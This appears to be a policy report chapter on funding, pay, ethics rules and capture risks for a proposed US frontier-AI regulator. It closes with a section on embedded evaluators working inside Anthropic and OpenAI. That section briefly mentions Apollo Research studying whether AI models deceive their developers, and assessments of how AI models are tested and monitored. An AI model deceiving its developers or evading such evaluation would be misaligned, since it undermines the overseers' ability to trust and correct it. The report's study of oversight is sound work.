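The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve. Its director requests what the bureau reasonably needs, up to a legal cap. Payday lenders argued that this violated the Constitution's rule that money may leave the Treasury only through "Appropriations made by Law", and in 2022 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit agreed. The Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation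 is simply a law that identifies a source of public money and authorises spending it for stated purposes. The bureau's statute did both, and early Congresses had funded the customs service and the post office in comparable ways. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that the arrangement let the bureau escape Congress's control over spending.

Congress could give an AI regulator permanent funding from a levy on developers. The history of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau suggests that this would protect the regulator less than supporters might hope. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve, which funds it, that it needed no new money for the next quarter. That July, Congress cut the cap on its funding by almost half. Since the president can dismiss a regulator's head at will, permanent funding also reduces Congress's influence over the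 regulator without reducing the president's. A statute could partly correct this by requiring the head to collect the full levy and spend a minimum share of it on testing.

### When five companies pay the bills

If five developers shared a $100 million annual budget equally, each would pay $20 million a year. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue, the threshold for the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties. The cost matters less than the influence the companies might gain, because each would provide a fifth of its regulator's income.

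The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former bank regulator, is a bad precedent for funding a regulator through industry fees. Washington Mutual, the largest savings bank it supervised, provided 12–15% of the office's revenue from 2003 to 2008, according to a Senate investigation. The office's examiners found serious problems in the bank's mortgage lending year after year, but its leaders did little about them, and the bank collapsed in 2008. Banks could also change regulators by changing their type of charter, so a strict regulator risked losing its income. Congress abolished the office in 2010. A single federal AI regulator wouldn't have to compete for fee-payers, though IVOs would if developers could choose among them.

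A fixed formula removes most of the bargaining over fees. Congress would set the total, or a cap on it, and the statute would divide it among developers by a measure they can't easily manipulate, such as the computation they used for training. The Treasury could collect the money, and a company would owe the same amount whether the regulator cleared its model or suspended it. Developers then couldn't threaten to withhold their fees, and the regulator would have no reason to please those that pay the most.

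The EU charges the largest online platforms a fee for supervising them but caps each company's fee at a small percentage of its worldwide profit, so companies that reported a loss paid nothing. A similar cap could exempt a frontier developer, which can spend billions and still report a loss. Meta and TikTok also sued over how the Commission calculated the fee, and in 2025 an EU court annulled the first fee decisions because the Commission had set the method in the wrong kind of legal act. Congress should therefore write the formula into the statute itself.

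The budget could shrink under any formula if one of the five companies fails, merges with another or stops training frontier models. The law could divide the missing share among the rest, but they would then pay more because a competitor had left. A reserve worth several months of spending would let the regulator keep its evaluators while Congress adjusted the rates.

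## What must it pay to hire people whom AI companies also want?

The estimate of roughly $70 million a year for 148 people assumes that technical staff earn no more than the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. Some AI companies pay researchers about twice that in salary, before any shares. Matching those salaries for 60 specialists would add about $12 million a year, but the main pay clause in the 2026 bills would not allow salaries that high.

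### The gap

Most federal professionals work under the General Schedule, a pay scale of 15 grades with a supplement for expensive cities. Salary plus supplement can't exceed $197,200 in 2026. In Washington and San Francisco, staff in the top grade reach that limit well before their last pay rise.

Britain's AI Security Institute advertised technical jobs in 2025 at salaries between £65,000 and £145,000. At the most senior level, about half of the pay was an allowance for technical talent on top of a normal civil service salary. The top figure is worth about $195,000, almost exactly the American ceiling. British salaries are generally lower, so the same sum is more competitive there. But Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic also hire in London, and the institute has still recruited senior people from the first two.

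American companies have to state salaries when they apply for work visas for foreign employees. In the filings Business Insider collected in early 2025, the average salary was about $292,000 for 29 technical employees at OpenAI and $387,500 for 14 at Anthropic. The samples are small and pay has probably risen since, but the filings are more reliable than rumours about individual offers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI advertised a salary of $555,000 plus shares for a head of preparedness, who leads its work on catastrophic risks and is the kind of person a regulator would also want to hire.

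Shares add much more than salary to the pay gap between AI companies and government. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. A few very large awards may raise that average, and employees can't always sell their shares when they want, but no plausible government salary could make up for losing the shares. A regulator can compete on salary for people who care about more than money or have already made enough.

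### Ways past the ceiling

An agency can already pay bonuses to recruit or keep people who are hard to replace. These bonuses are normally limited to 25% of salary, and total pay for the year can't exceed $253,100, so an engineer at the salary ceiling could receive about $246,500 in total. To pay more than that, or to pay it as regular salary, the agency needs one of several special powers.

| Route | Who may use it | Limit in 2026 |
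|---|---|---|
| Critical position pay | Any agency, with approval from the Office of Personnel Management; at most 800 posts across the government | $253,100, or more if the president approves |
| Technical experts at NIST | NIST, for up to 15 people | The vice president's official salary, $292,300 |
| Separate financial scales | The bank regulators and the SEC | Set by each agency; senior staff can earn more than $250,000 |
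| Defence research | DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, and some similar offices | About $228,000 for most posts and $380,000 for a handful at DARPA |
| Medical product scientists | The Food and Drug Administration | The president's salary, $400,000 |
| Loans of staff | Any agency, from universities, state governments and some non-profits | The lender's own pay |
| Temporary experts | Any agency, usually for up to a year | Normally a daily rate within the top ordinary grade |

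An agency can use critical position pay without a new law, but it must show that the job needs exceptional expertise and is crucial to the agency's work. Agencies have used only a small fraction of the 800 positions available. The White House budget office is also consulted on requests, which gives the president's staff a say in how much a regulator can pay its experts.

Congress created the separate pay scales for bank regulators in the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989, after hundreds of savings banks collapsed. It also directed the agencies to keep their pay comparable so that they wouldn't bid against one another. The SEC stayed on the ordinary scale until 2002, when Congress let it match the bank regulators. The higher pay goes to lawyers and administrators as well as specialists, which avoids much of the resentment inside an agency but costs more than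 raising pay for specialists alone.

DARPA hires scientists for terms of up to four years, with a possible extension of two. This suits research projects of limited length but works less well for a regulator, because the term of the engineer who found a problem could easily end before the case against the developer does.

The Food and Drug Administration is the most useful precedent. In 2016, after the agency had struggled for years to fill its scientific posts, Congress let it pay scientists up to the president's salary. It is an ordinary agency inside a department, and its scientists judge whether companies may sell their products. An AI bill could copy that pay limit almost word for word.

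Staff loans under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 last up to two years and can be extended for two more. The home institution keeps the person on its payroll and the agency can reimburse some or all of the cost, which allows high pay without a new law. In 2013 the National Science Foundation's inspector general examined 184 people on such loans and found that, on average, each cost about $36,000 a year more than a permanent employee. AI companies can't lend staff this way because the law doesn't cover for-profit businesses.

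Borrowed staff may also be unable to make the most important decisions. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan, the Great American AI Act draft would have required every temporary fellow doing AI work for an agency, including contractors and consultants, to certify that they would not perform "inherently governmental functions". A fellow could test a model and explain the result, but an employee would have to decide whether to penalise the developer.

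### What the bills would allow

The June House draft of the Great American AI Act had the most generous of the pay clauses. It would have let the Secretary of Commerce hire "scientific, engineering, and professional personnel" for CAISI and set their basic pay "at rates not in excess of the highest total annual compensation payable" to the vice president. The draft identifies the vice president's salary only by its section number in federal law. Congress has for years frozen the vice president's actual pay below the official rate, but other pay limits have continued to follow the official rate.

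The clause would have applied despite any other law on the "appointment, number, classification, or compensation of employees". The Secretary could therefore have skipped the normal competition for a post, ignored limits on the number of specialists and set a salary without assigning the job to a grade. "Professional" could plausibly cover lawyers and auditors as well as engineers. The draft also removed the limit of 15 from NIST's existing power to hire experts, so the rest of NIST could have hired more of them on the same terms.

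By paying $292,300, CAISI could have matched the average OpenAI salary in the visa data, but this would still have been about $95,000 less than Anthropic's average. The draft set no salary for CAISI's director, whom the Secretary would have appointed separately, so the director might have earned less than some of the staff.

The draft clause would also have let the Secretary of Commerce, who promotes the AI industry, decide what each evaluator earned. A Secretary who disliked a test result could have withheld a raise from the person who produced it. Publishing pay bands and leaving individual decisions to the center's director would reduce that risk without lowering the pay limit.

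The whole section, including the hiring power, would have expired three years after enactment, so someone leaving a company for CAISI could not have been sure that the center would still have a legal basis in year four. In each of the three years, the director would have had to report staffing gaps to Congress and recommend ways to fill them, such as fellowships and rotations from industry.

The narrower bill that the House Science Committee took up in June, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), used nearly the same pay clause but limited it to 15 people. Paying all 15 the highest permitted salary would have cost about $1.4 million a year more than paying them the ordinary maximum, or 7% of the bill's $20 million budget. The amendment would have lasted five years, and it allowed "talent exchanges" with similar institutes in friendly countries. An exchange with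 Britain could temporarily bring in an experienced evaluator without a bidding war.

The amendment would have created only a testing office that issues no orders, and fifteen well-paid people might be enough for that. A regulator with 33 evaluators and 59 people building tests would need more of them.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act has no pay clause. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes nine sections, none about hiring. The new Under Secretary would not work for NIST and so could not use NIST's power to hire 15 experts. The office would have to rely on bonuses, loans and critical position pay.

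The regulator's staff would need to judge the work of people who could earn far more. The U.S. House of Representatives text would require an applicant for an independent verification organisation (IVO) licence to submit a plan covering its benchmarks, methods and the "technical qualifications" of its staff. The Under Secretary would then have to find that every part of the plan was adequate. IVOs can pay what they like, so they would probably hire many of the engineers who might otherwise have reviewed those plans for the government.

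Of the November and December bills, the SAFE AI Act draft would depend most on government salaries, because its evaluators would be officials. Under Trahan's revised bill or Schiff's MONITOR Act, the government would need fewer highly paid experts, but those experts would still have to recognise a poor private assessment. The June draft gave CAISI a special pay scale, but offered the Labor Department up to 20 AI experts at the top grade of the ordinary scale. That seems sensible, since frontier developers make fewer offers to economists who study AI's effect on jobs than to people who can find hidden abilities in a model.

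### Pay outside the federal scales

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) would not be bound by the federal pay limits, because industry funding would let it pay what *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* calls "market wages". FINRA, the industry-funded SRO for stockbrokers, pays its chief executive more than $2 million a year, far more than any civil servant earns.

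Pay can be political even when a statute requires it to be comparable with private-sector salaries, as it does for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors. For years the board's chair earned about $673,000 and the other members about $547,000, far more than the SEC commissioners who supervise them. When the SEC approved the board's 2026 budget, it cut the chair's salary by about half and the other members' by about two-fifths.

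Those cuts were to board members' pay, and an AI body might care more about what it can pay its engineers. But the supervising agency controlled the budget, and critics had complained about the salaries for years. A private AI regulator whose evaluators earned $500,000 could expect the same complaints. If Congress wants an SRO because it can set its own salaries, the statute should define how far the supervising agency may interfere with them.

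### Does higher pay help?

The SEC is the best American test case, but the evidence from it is mixed. The Government Accountability Office found that about a third of the SEC's staff left between 1998 and 2000, and that those who left often blamed their pay. Turnover among its lawyers, accountants and examiners reached 15% in 2000, more than twice the rate for similar jobs across the government.

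Turnover then fell to 9% in 2001, before the new pay scale took effect. The technology boom had ended and law firms were hiring less. Turnover was mostly lower still in the years that followed, and higher pay probably helped, but simply comparing the years before and after 2002 would overstate its effect. An AI regulator should likewise expect to lose the most staff when AI companies are growing fastest, which is also when it has the most work to do.

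Higher pay also did not keep SEC staff happy. In 2013, when the agency had paid more than the ordinary federal pay scale for over a decade, the Government Accountability Office surveyed its staff and reported low morale, distrust of managers and a culture that discouraged risk. In 2025 the SEC lost roughly 15% of its staff within months, many through buyouts the new administration offered.

A randomised experiment in Mexico gives clearer evidence about recruitment. Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi (2013) studied a government programme that needed local development workers. It advertised salaries of 5,000 pesos a month at randomly chosen recruitment sites and 3,750 at the others. The higher salary attracted applicants who scored better on intelligence tests and were no less interested in public service. People offered the higher salary were also more likely to accept the job.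 Dal Bó and his colleagues estimated that a 1% rise in pay increases the number of people willing to take the job by about 2%.

That figure does not apply directly to AI researchers in San Francisco, where shares are worth more than salaries. The result about motivation may apply better there. High public pay in Mexico did not attract people who only wanted the money, which opponents of such pay often worry about.

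Special pay powers can also go unused. In 2014 Congress let the Department of Homeland Security design its own pay and hiring system for cybersecurity experts, but the department didn't launch it until November 2021. A new AI regulator would do better with a simple pay limit in its statute than with permission to design its own personnel system.

### What it would cost

Suppose the regulator pays 60 specialists $200,000 above the General Schedule ceiling, or $397,200 each. The extra salaries would cost $12 million a year. That is 12% of a $100 million budget, or four-fifths of the roughly $15 million that CAISI has now. Pension contributions and payroll taxes rise with salary, so the full extra cost would be nearer $15 million.

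The June draft would not have allowed this, because its limit was $95,100 above the ceiling. Paying sixty specialists the maximum would have cost $5.7 million a year more than paying them at the ceiling. A limit of $400,000, like the one for scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, would be just high enough for the larger salaries.

For the same $12 million, the regulator could hire about 34 more technical employees at ordinary pay, if each costs $350,000 in total, as IFP estimates. That would be the better use of the money if good candidates were waiting for jobs. If they aren't, some of the new posts will stay empty and others will go to people who can't do the hardest work.

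Better retention alone would not justify the expense. If a new evaluator needs six months to become fully useful, 60 evaluators who each stay two years are fully productive for three-quarters of their time, the equivalent of 45 people. If they stay four years, the equivalent is 52.5. The extra 7.5 people are worth about $2.6 million a year at IFP's cost per person. Better work has to justify the rest of the $12 million, which means attracting people who notice dangers that an average evaluator would miss. That benefit is plausible for a regulator whose decisions can depend on one difficult test, but it is hard to prove in advance.

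The regulator could hire more people on the same budget if it paid the higher salaries only to those it couldn't hire for less. An expert in eliciting AI models' hidden capabilities may need $390,000, while a capable software engineer who maintains the testing system might accept $250,000.

### Fairness, resentment and the bidding war

The fairness objection is that a 35-year-old evaluator would earn more than the Secretary of Commerce, whose official salary is $253,100, and twice as much as a nuclear safety engineer with thirty years' experience. The engineer's work is no less important, but pay in most jobs also depends on what other employers offer, and the government already accepts this for its doctors and bank examiners. The General Schedule is itself unfair to experts. The Congressional Budget Office (2024) estimated that federal employees with doctorates or professional degrees cost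 about a fifth less in pay and benefits than similar workers in private companies, while those with little education cost considerably more.

Resentment over pay inside the regulator could do more practical harm. A lawyer who has to defend a test result in court works closely with the evaluator who produced it, and may earn half as much. Putting all staff on a higher pay scale, as the SEC does, would help. Giving the other 88 people an extra $40,000 each would cost about $3.5 million.

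Public resentment is harder to manage because federal salaries are generally public. A politician who wants to weaken the regulator can look up its highest earners and read out their salaries. Funding the salaries from fees on developers would reduce complaints about taxpayers' money, but not complaints that regulators are paid too much.

AI companies can always offer more than the regulator, but it doesn't have to match their highest offers. In 2025 Meta offered a few AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million, which no regulator could approach. The regulator needs a few dozen good evaluators rather than those particular researchers, and some good evaluators would accept less money for the right job. A researcher earning $387,500 would lose about half of that salary at the ordinary federal pay ceiling and a quarter at the vice president's rate. Some people with a mortgage and two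 children who couldn't accept the larger cut will accept the smaller one.

The alternative is to recruit people who already own valuable shares and no longer need a large salary. Some would be excellent, but if they made up most of the staff, many of the regulator's employees would have gotten their wealth from the companies it oversees.

### What else attracts people, and what drives them away

A regulator can offer some things that companies can't. Its evaluators could examine unreleased models from every major developer, while a researcher at OpenAI sees only OpenAI's. They could also publish findings that a company would prefer to keep private, if the statute allowed it. People who joined an AI company because they worried about the technology may accept a much lower salary in exchange for the power to stop a dangerous release.

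This appeal depends on real access to models and enough computing power. Evaluators who spend months waiting for a developer's permission or for computing time will soon be tempted to return to better-paid jobs. Spending on computing may therefore help retain engineers as much as spending on their salaries. Running models for evaluation is cheap enough that the regulator should be able to afford both.

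The regulator also needs to hire quickly, because an AI company can make an offer within weeks. Federal agencies took about 100 days on average to hire someone in 2023, and vetting for a security clearance can add to the delay. At the end of 2023, the Office of Personnel Management let agencies hire for several kinds of AI job without the usual ranking of candidates, which removes one slow step. Congress could give the regulator that power permanently.

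The government used to compensate for lower pay with job security, but it lost much of that advantage in 2025, when about 317,000 federal employees left, some by choice and some because the administration dismissed them. NIST fired 73 people who were still on probation, the period at the start of a federal job when dismissal is easiest. Anyone recruited from an AI company would also start on probation. In early 2026 the Office of Personnel Management completed a rule that lets the president move some career posts that influence policy into a category with much weaker protection against dismissal.

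The administration has presented short terms in government as an advantage. Its US Tech Force, announced in December 2025, aimed to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms at roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Such terms may suit young engineers who want experience, but they leave little time to learn how several secretive companies work. They also mean that the regulator's most experienced staff are always close to leaving.

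A statute could offer specialists four-year contracts, renewable once, with a large payment if the government ended the contract early for reasons other than poor performance or misconduct. Courts might not let such a contract stop the president from dismissing an official with significant authority, but the payment would still make leaving a company less risky. It would cost the regulator nothing in years when nobody was dismissed.

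## How can it hire from AI companies and work inside them without being captured?

A regulator is captured when it serves the companies it oversees instead of the public, which can happen without bribery. In the classic account of capture, published in 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An AI regulator would be unusually exposed to capture because it would hire many of its evaluators from the few companies it oversees, might station them in those companies' offices, and would lose many of them back to the same companies.

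An evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI next year may hesitate to write a report that embarrasses it, and one who used to work there may trust former colleagues more than the evidence justifies. Even people who owe nothing to any company may share the industry's assumptions if they have spent their careers among AI researchers, for instance that it is normal to release a model and repair it later. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture.

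Relying on a company for information can influence even someone with no ties to the industry. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it relied partly on internal documents, written answers and staff interviews provided by the company. Such an evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who answer its questions. Requiring officials to sell their shares does not remove that incentive or the influence of friendships.

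### What the law already forbids

Section 208 of the federal criminal code bans officials from working on a matter that could affect their own finances. The ban also covers matters that could affect the finances of a spouse, a minor child, or any company with which the official is negotiating for a job. An evaluator who begins job talks with Google therefore has to stop working on Google's models. Violators face up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the violation is wilful.

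The rules exempt diversified funds and small holdings in listed companies, normally up to $15,000 when the company is directly involved in the matter. An agency can also waive the ban if it decides the interest is too small to affect the official's judgement. In 2025 the White House gave David Sacks waivers that let him advise on AI and cryptocurrency while keeping some technology investments. How strict a waiver is depends on the person who signs it, and since *Slaughter* that person is likely to answer to someone the president can dismiss.

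A separate ethics regulation normally bars new officials for one year from cases involving their former employer, unless the agency authorises the work. The period is two years if the company paid the person more than $10,000 outside its usual pay plan after learning about the government job.

Officials can take a job with a company they regulated the day after they leave government, and advise it behind the scenes. But they may never represent someone else before the government in a specific case they worked on, and senior officials can't lobby their old agency on anyone's behalf for a year after leaving.

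The one-year rule applies to most officials whose basic pay is at least 86.5% of a certain executive salary, or about $197,200 in 2026. Ordinary staff never reach that threshold because their supplement for working in expensive cities doesn't count as basic pay. An evaluator paid near the limit in the June House draft would have been well above the threshold, so raising salaries would also have imposed a waiting period on the regulator's best-paid experts.

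A bank examiner who has led the supervision of a bank for at least two of their last 12 months in government can't take any pay from that bank for a year after leaving. Congress could copy this rule for AI evaluators.

Officials who have to sell shares can postpone the capital gains tax if they obtain a certificate of divestiture from the Office of Government Ethics before the sale and put the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days. Neither this deferral nor section 208 would normally cover employees of a private self-regulatory organisation (SRO), so Congress would have to write equivalent rules for them.

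### A researcher with unsold shares

Suppose a researcher leaves a private AI company for the regulator. She owns shares worth $3 million that cost her $200,000. If she sold them without a certificate, she would owe about $666,000 in federal tax, which is 23.8% of the $2.8 million gain. With a certificate she could postpone the tax, so it would not be a good reason to keep the shares.

Someone the regulator hires from an AI company may be unable to sell her shares in it. Private companies usually restrict sales of their shares, and many employees can sell only when the company arranges a buyer, perhaps once or twice a year. The exemption for small holdings covers only listed companies, so it doesn't help her. Until she sells, she can't do many of the tasks the regulator hired her for.

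| Task | While she holds the shares | After the sale, in her first year away from the company | After that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test her former employer's model, or help decide a penalty against it | Closed | Closed unless the agency authorises it | Open |
| Test a competitor's model | Closed if the result could change the value of her shares | Open | Open |
| Write rules for frontier developers | Closed | Open | Open |
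| Research general testing methods | Usually open | Open | Open |

Testing competitors' models is a problem for her because there are so few developers. If her test led the government to suspend a rival's model, customers might move to her old company and raise the value of her shares. She also can't work on the rules for frontier developers, because section 208 covers rules aimed at a small, identifiable group of companies as well as individual cases.

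Her old employer therefore decides when she can sell, and so when the regulator can make full use of her. A statute could remove this power by requiring every large developer to buy back the shares of anyone who joins the regulator, within 90 days, at the price of its latest share sale. Fixing the price this way would also keep the company from rewarding departing employees with a generous one. The problem is harder for a researcher whose husband works at another developer and is paid partly in shares, because the same ban applies to her and she can't make him resign.

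### Do regulators go easy on future employers?

The evidence on moves between regulators and industry is less damning than the phrase "revolving door" suggests. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) used publicly available CVs to trace the careers of more than 35,000 current and former bank regulators. They found that moves in both directions increased when enforcement was intense, whereas one might expect more regulators to move to banks when enforcement was weak if they were trading leniency for jobs. They think banks were hiring people who understood complicated rules, an explanation they call "regulatory schooling". They also found that regulators, especially the better educated, were staying in regulatory jobs for shorter periods.

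Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by how much of the investors' losses the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the SEC had, if anything, been tougher than the rest. But smaller groups of lawyers who had more reason to please a future employer showed some signs of leniency.

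Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster (2017) studied financial firms that hired former regulators. Several measures of the firms' risk fell soon after the hires, and there was little sign that regulators had gone easy on the firms that later hired them. A firm that hires an ex-regulator may simply be getting someone who knows how to manage risk, but a firm that has already decided to be more careful may be more likely to hire one.

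The evidence on patent examiners looks worse. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. The examiners were also more generous to other firms that might have hired them, and the extra patents tended to be lower quality.

The studies disagree partly because the employers wanted different things. A law firm that defends companies wants a lawyer with a record of winning, and it isn't the defendant in her cases. A patent examiner deals directly with applicants who may later offer him a job, and each decision depends heavily on his judgement. The studies also measure different outcomes. Lucca and his colleagues counted job moves rather than decisions, so they could have missed some lenient regulators.

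An AI evaluator's position would be closer to the patent examiner's. The evaluator would judge a few companies, any of which might later hire them, and the results would often need interpretation. A developer might still prefer to hire the person who found a flaw everyone else missed. A regulator can encourage this by naming evaluators on published findings, so that good work helps their careers more than leniency does.

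### What happens when the law restricts such moves

Restricting the jobs that regulators can take after they leave also has drawbacks. Marc Law and Cheryl Long (2011) compared utility commissioners in states with and without such restrictions. Commissioners under restrictions were less likely to move to the private sector, but they also had less expertise and served shorter terms.

Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao (2022) used federal payroll records to study the one-year rule for senior officials. An unusually large number of salaries stopped just below the level where the rule begins, which suggests that some officials care about jobs in industry. They estimated that in agencies with wide regulatory powers and frequent contact with high-paying industries, about a third of regulators responded to the rule, giving up roughly 5% of their potential pay to avoid it. These regulators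 also issued fewer regulations, and those regulations cost companies less.

This is better evidence that outside jobs influence officials than a count of departures, because it includes people who only wanted to keep the option of leaving. It also shows a flaw in tying a waiting period to salary. An AI statute should tie the period to the work, so that everyone who evaluates a developer's models faces the same restriction regardless of pay.

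### How examiners work inside banks

A resident examiner is a regulator's employee who works inside a regulated company with continuing access to its systems and staff. Regulators keep teams of them at the largest American banks. The examiners read risk reports and the minutes of internal committees, meet managers regularly and examine particular activities, such as mortgage lending, in more depth. When they find a fault, they can tell the bank in writing to correct it by a deadline. They also contribute to a confidential rating that affects what the bank may do, including whether it may buy other banks.

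The law gives examiners access to the bank's records, and the bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. But most of what they find stays confidential, partly because bad news could start a run on the bank. The regulator publishes formal enforcement orders but not ordinary findings or ratings, so outsiders can't easily tell whether examiners are strict.

In 2009, the president of the New York Federal Reserve, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had failed to act on the dangers that led to the financial crisis. Beim's team interviewed about two dozen people there, who described supervisors as too deferential to bankers, afraid to contradict their superiors and so intent on consensus that they weakened strong findings. Some thought they had to stay friendly with a bank to get information from it, and one reported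 seeing capture set in within three weeks.

The interviews took place just after a crisis, when people tend to see the warning signs more clearly than they did beforehand. Beim also had no comparison group of supervisors who worked away from the banks, so he couldn't show that working inside them caused the deference. Much of what he described came from the Federal Reserve's own managers. Still, the people he interviewed had little to gain by criticising their own institution.

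Regulators usually guard against capture by rotating their staff. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency moves its lead examiners at large banks after about five years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits its resident inspectors to about seven years at a plant. A newcomer owes the company's staff no favours and may question habits that a predecessor had stopped noticing. But if capture can set in within three weeks, a move after five years is too late to prevent it, and the new examiner has the same managers and the same need for information.

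Having two agencies take turns examining a company may limit leniency more than rotating examiners within one agency. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) studied state-chartered banks that federal and state regulators take turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered the same banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. The revolving door did not seem to explain the state regulators' leniency, which had more to do with concern for the local economy and, to some extent, with resources. A second agency can therefore find problems the first one missed even when no one at the first is corrupt.

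### Evaluators inside AI companies

The argument for placing evaluators inside AI companies is that outsiders often see a model too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The non-profit METR and Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, had both worked with AI companies from outside before 2026. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators work inside their companies.

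Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in October. A Ukrainian report on the arrangement (Sizov, 2026) puts the team at six people and quotes the terms and Anthropic's comparison to resident bank examiners. OpenAI followed a month later with four assessors: METR, Apollo, the research non-profit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe much narrower access.

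| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners in large banks | All records, by law | The regulator decides, and keeps ordinary findings secret |
| METR at Anthropic | Company laptops, offices and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | METR publishes. Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in preset categories, such as customer data and model architecture |
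| Apollo at OpenAI, six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Apollo publishes. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, for six weeks | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Transluce publishes, but nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

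OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce says it does not have the "employee-like" access that Sam Altman promised in September. Its full findings, including those about internal models, will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can press the company to act, but the public won't know what the committee has read.

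Conversations with employees are also restricted. If employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contact Apollo, Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that such conversations "help you find your blind spots" and that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

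According to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo also can't publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way, though it can say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but if an employee tells Apollo about a problem that left no written trace, Apollo can't include it in the report without OpenAI's agreement.

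METR's first major report from inside Anthropic shows how much evidence redaction can remove. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews. The work began in August, before Anthropic announced the October terms, and the company could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered.

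METR also used its freedom to disagree. In a companion review, it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A captured evaluator probably wouldn't have published that. But readers can't judge the disagreement for themselves because they don't have the evidence.

A British parliamentary committee has run into the same problem. Its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report, and the company declined. In a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), he asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that a reason not to publish something is not a reason to withhold it from a committee that can keep it secret. A regulator with a legal right to the unredacted text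 could require the company to provide it.

### How independent are these evaluators?

Anthropic argues that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies have given it access to and free use of their models. Anthropic's own draft bill is less strict and, according to Bot Mutiny, would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who wants the contract renewed could still feel some pressure.

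The main complaints about METR concern social ties and access rather than money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR would pass the independence test for accountants, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. The objection about access is the more serious one. Almost anyone qualified to evaluate these models will know people who build them, but a statute could take away the company's power to end the examination.

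*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long worried about AI. These critics fear that a shared outlook makes evaluators too alarmed, while Gyges fears that it makes them too trusting. Either way, a regulator would benefit from hiring some people from aviation safety, banking or medicine who belong to neither circle.

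Goodfire's position is more awkward because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its assessment, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He takes Goodfire's reported refusal to sell as a sign of its motives. But no ordinary rule would treat an assessor as independent if the company it assesses could buy it.

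### Putting government evaluators inside

The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies by law rather than by invitation. Developers could not choose the evaluators or remove them after a bad report, and the evaluators would see the results for internal models that Transluce can't publish. Adam Schiff also wants the law to require monitors inside AI companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he called for "truly independent monitors", though his later bill relies on private assessors.

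*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes examiners modelled on those in large banks and nuclear plants. It also cites a military precedent, the Defense Contract Management Agency, whose staff work inside weapons manufacturers' plants and watch production. Those inspectors check products the government is buying, so their employer has a direct interest in finding faults.

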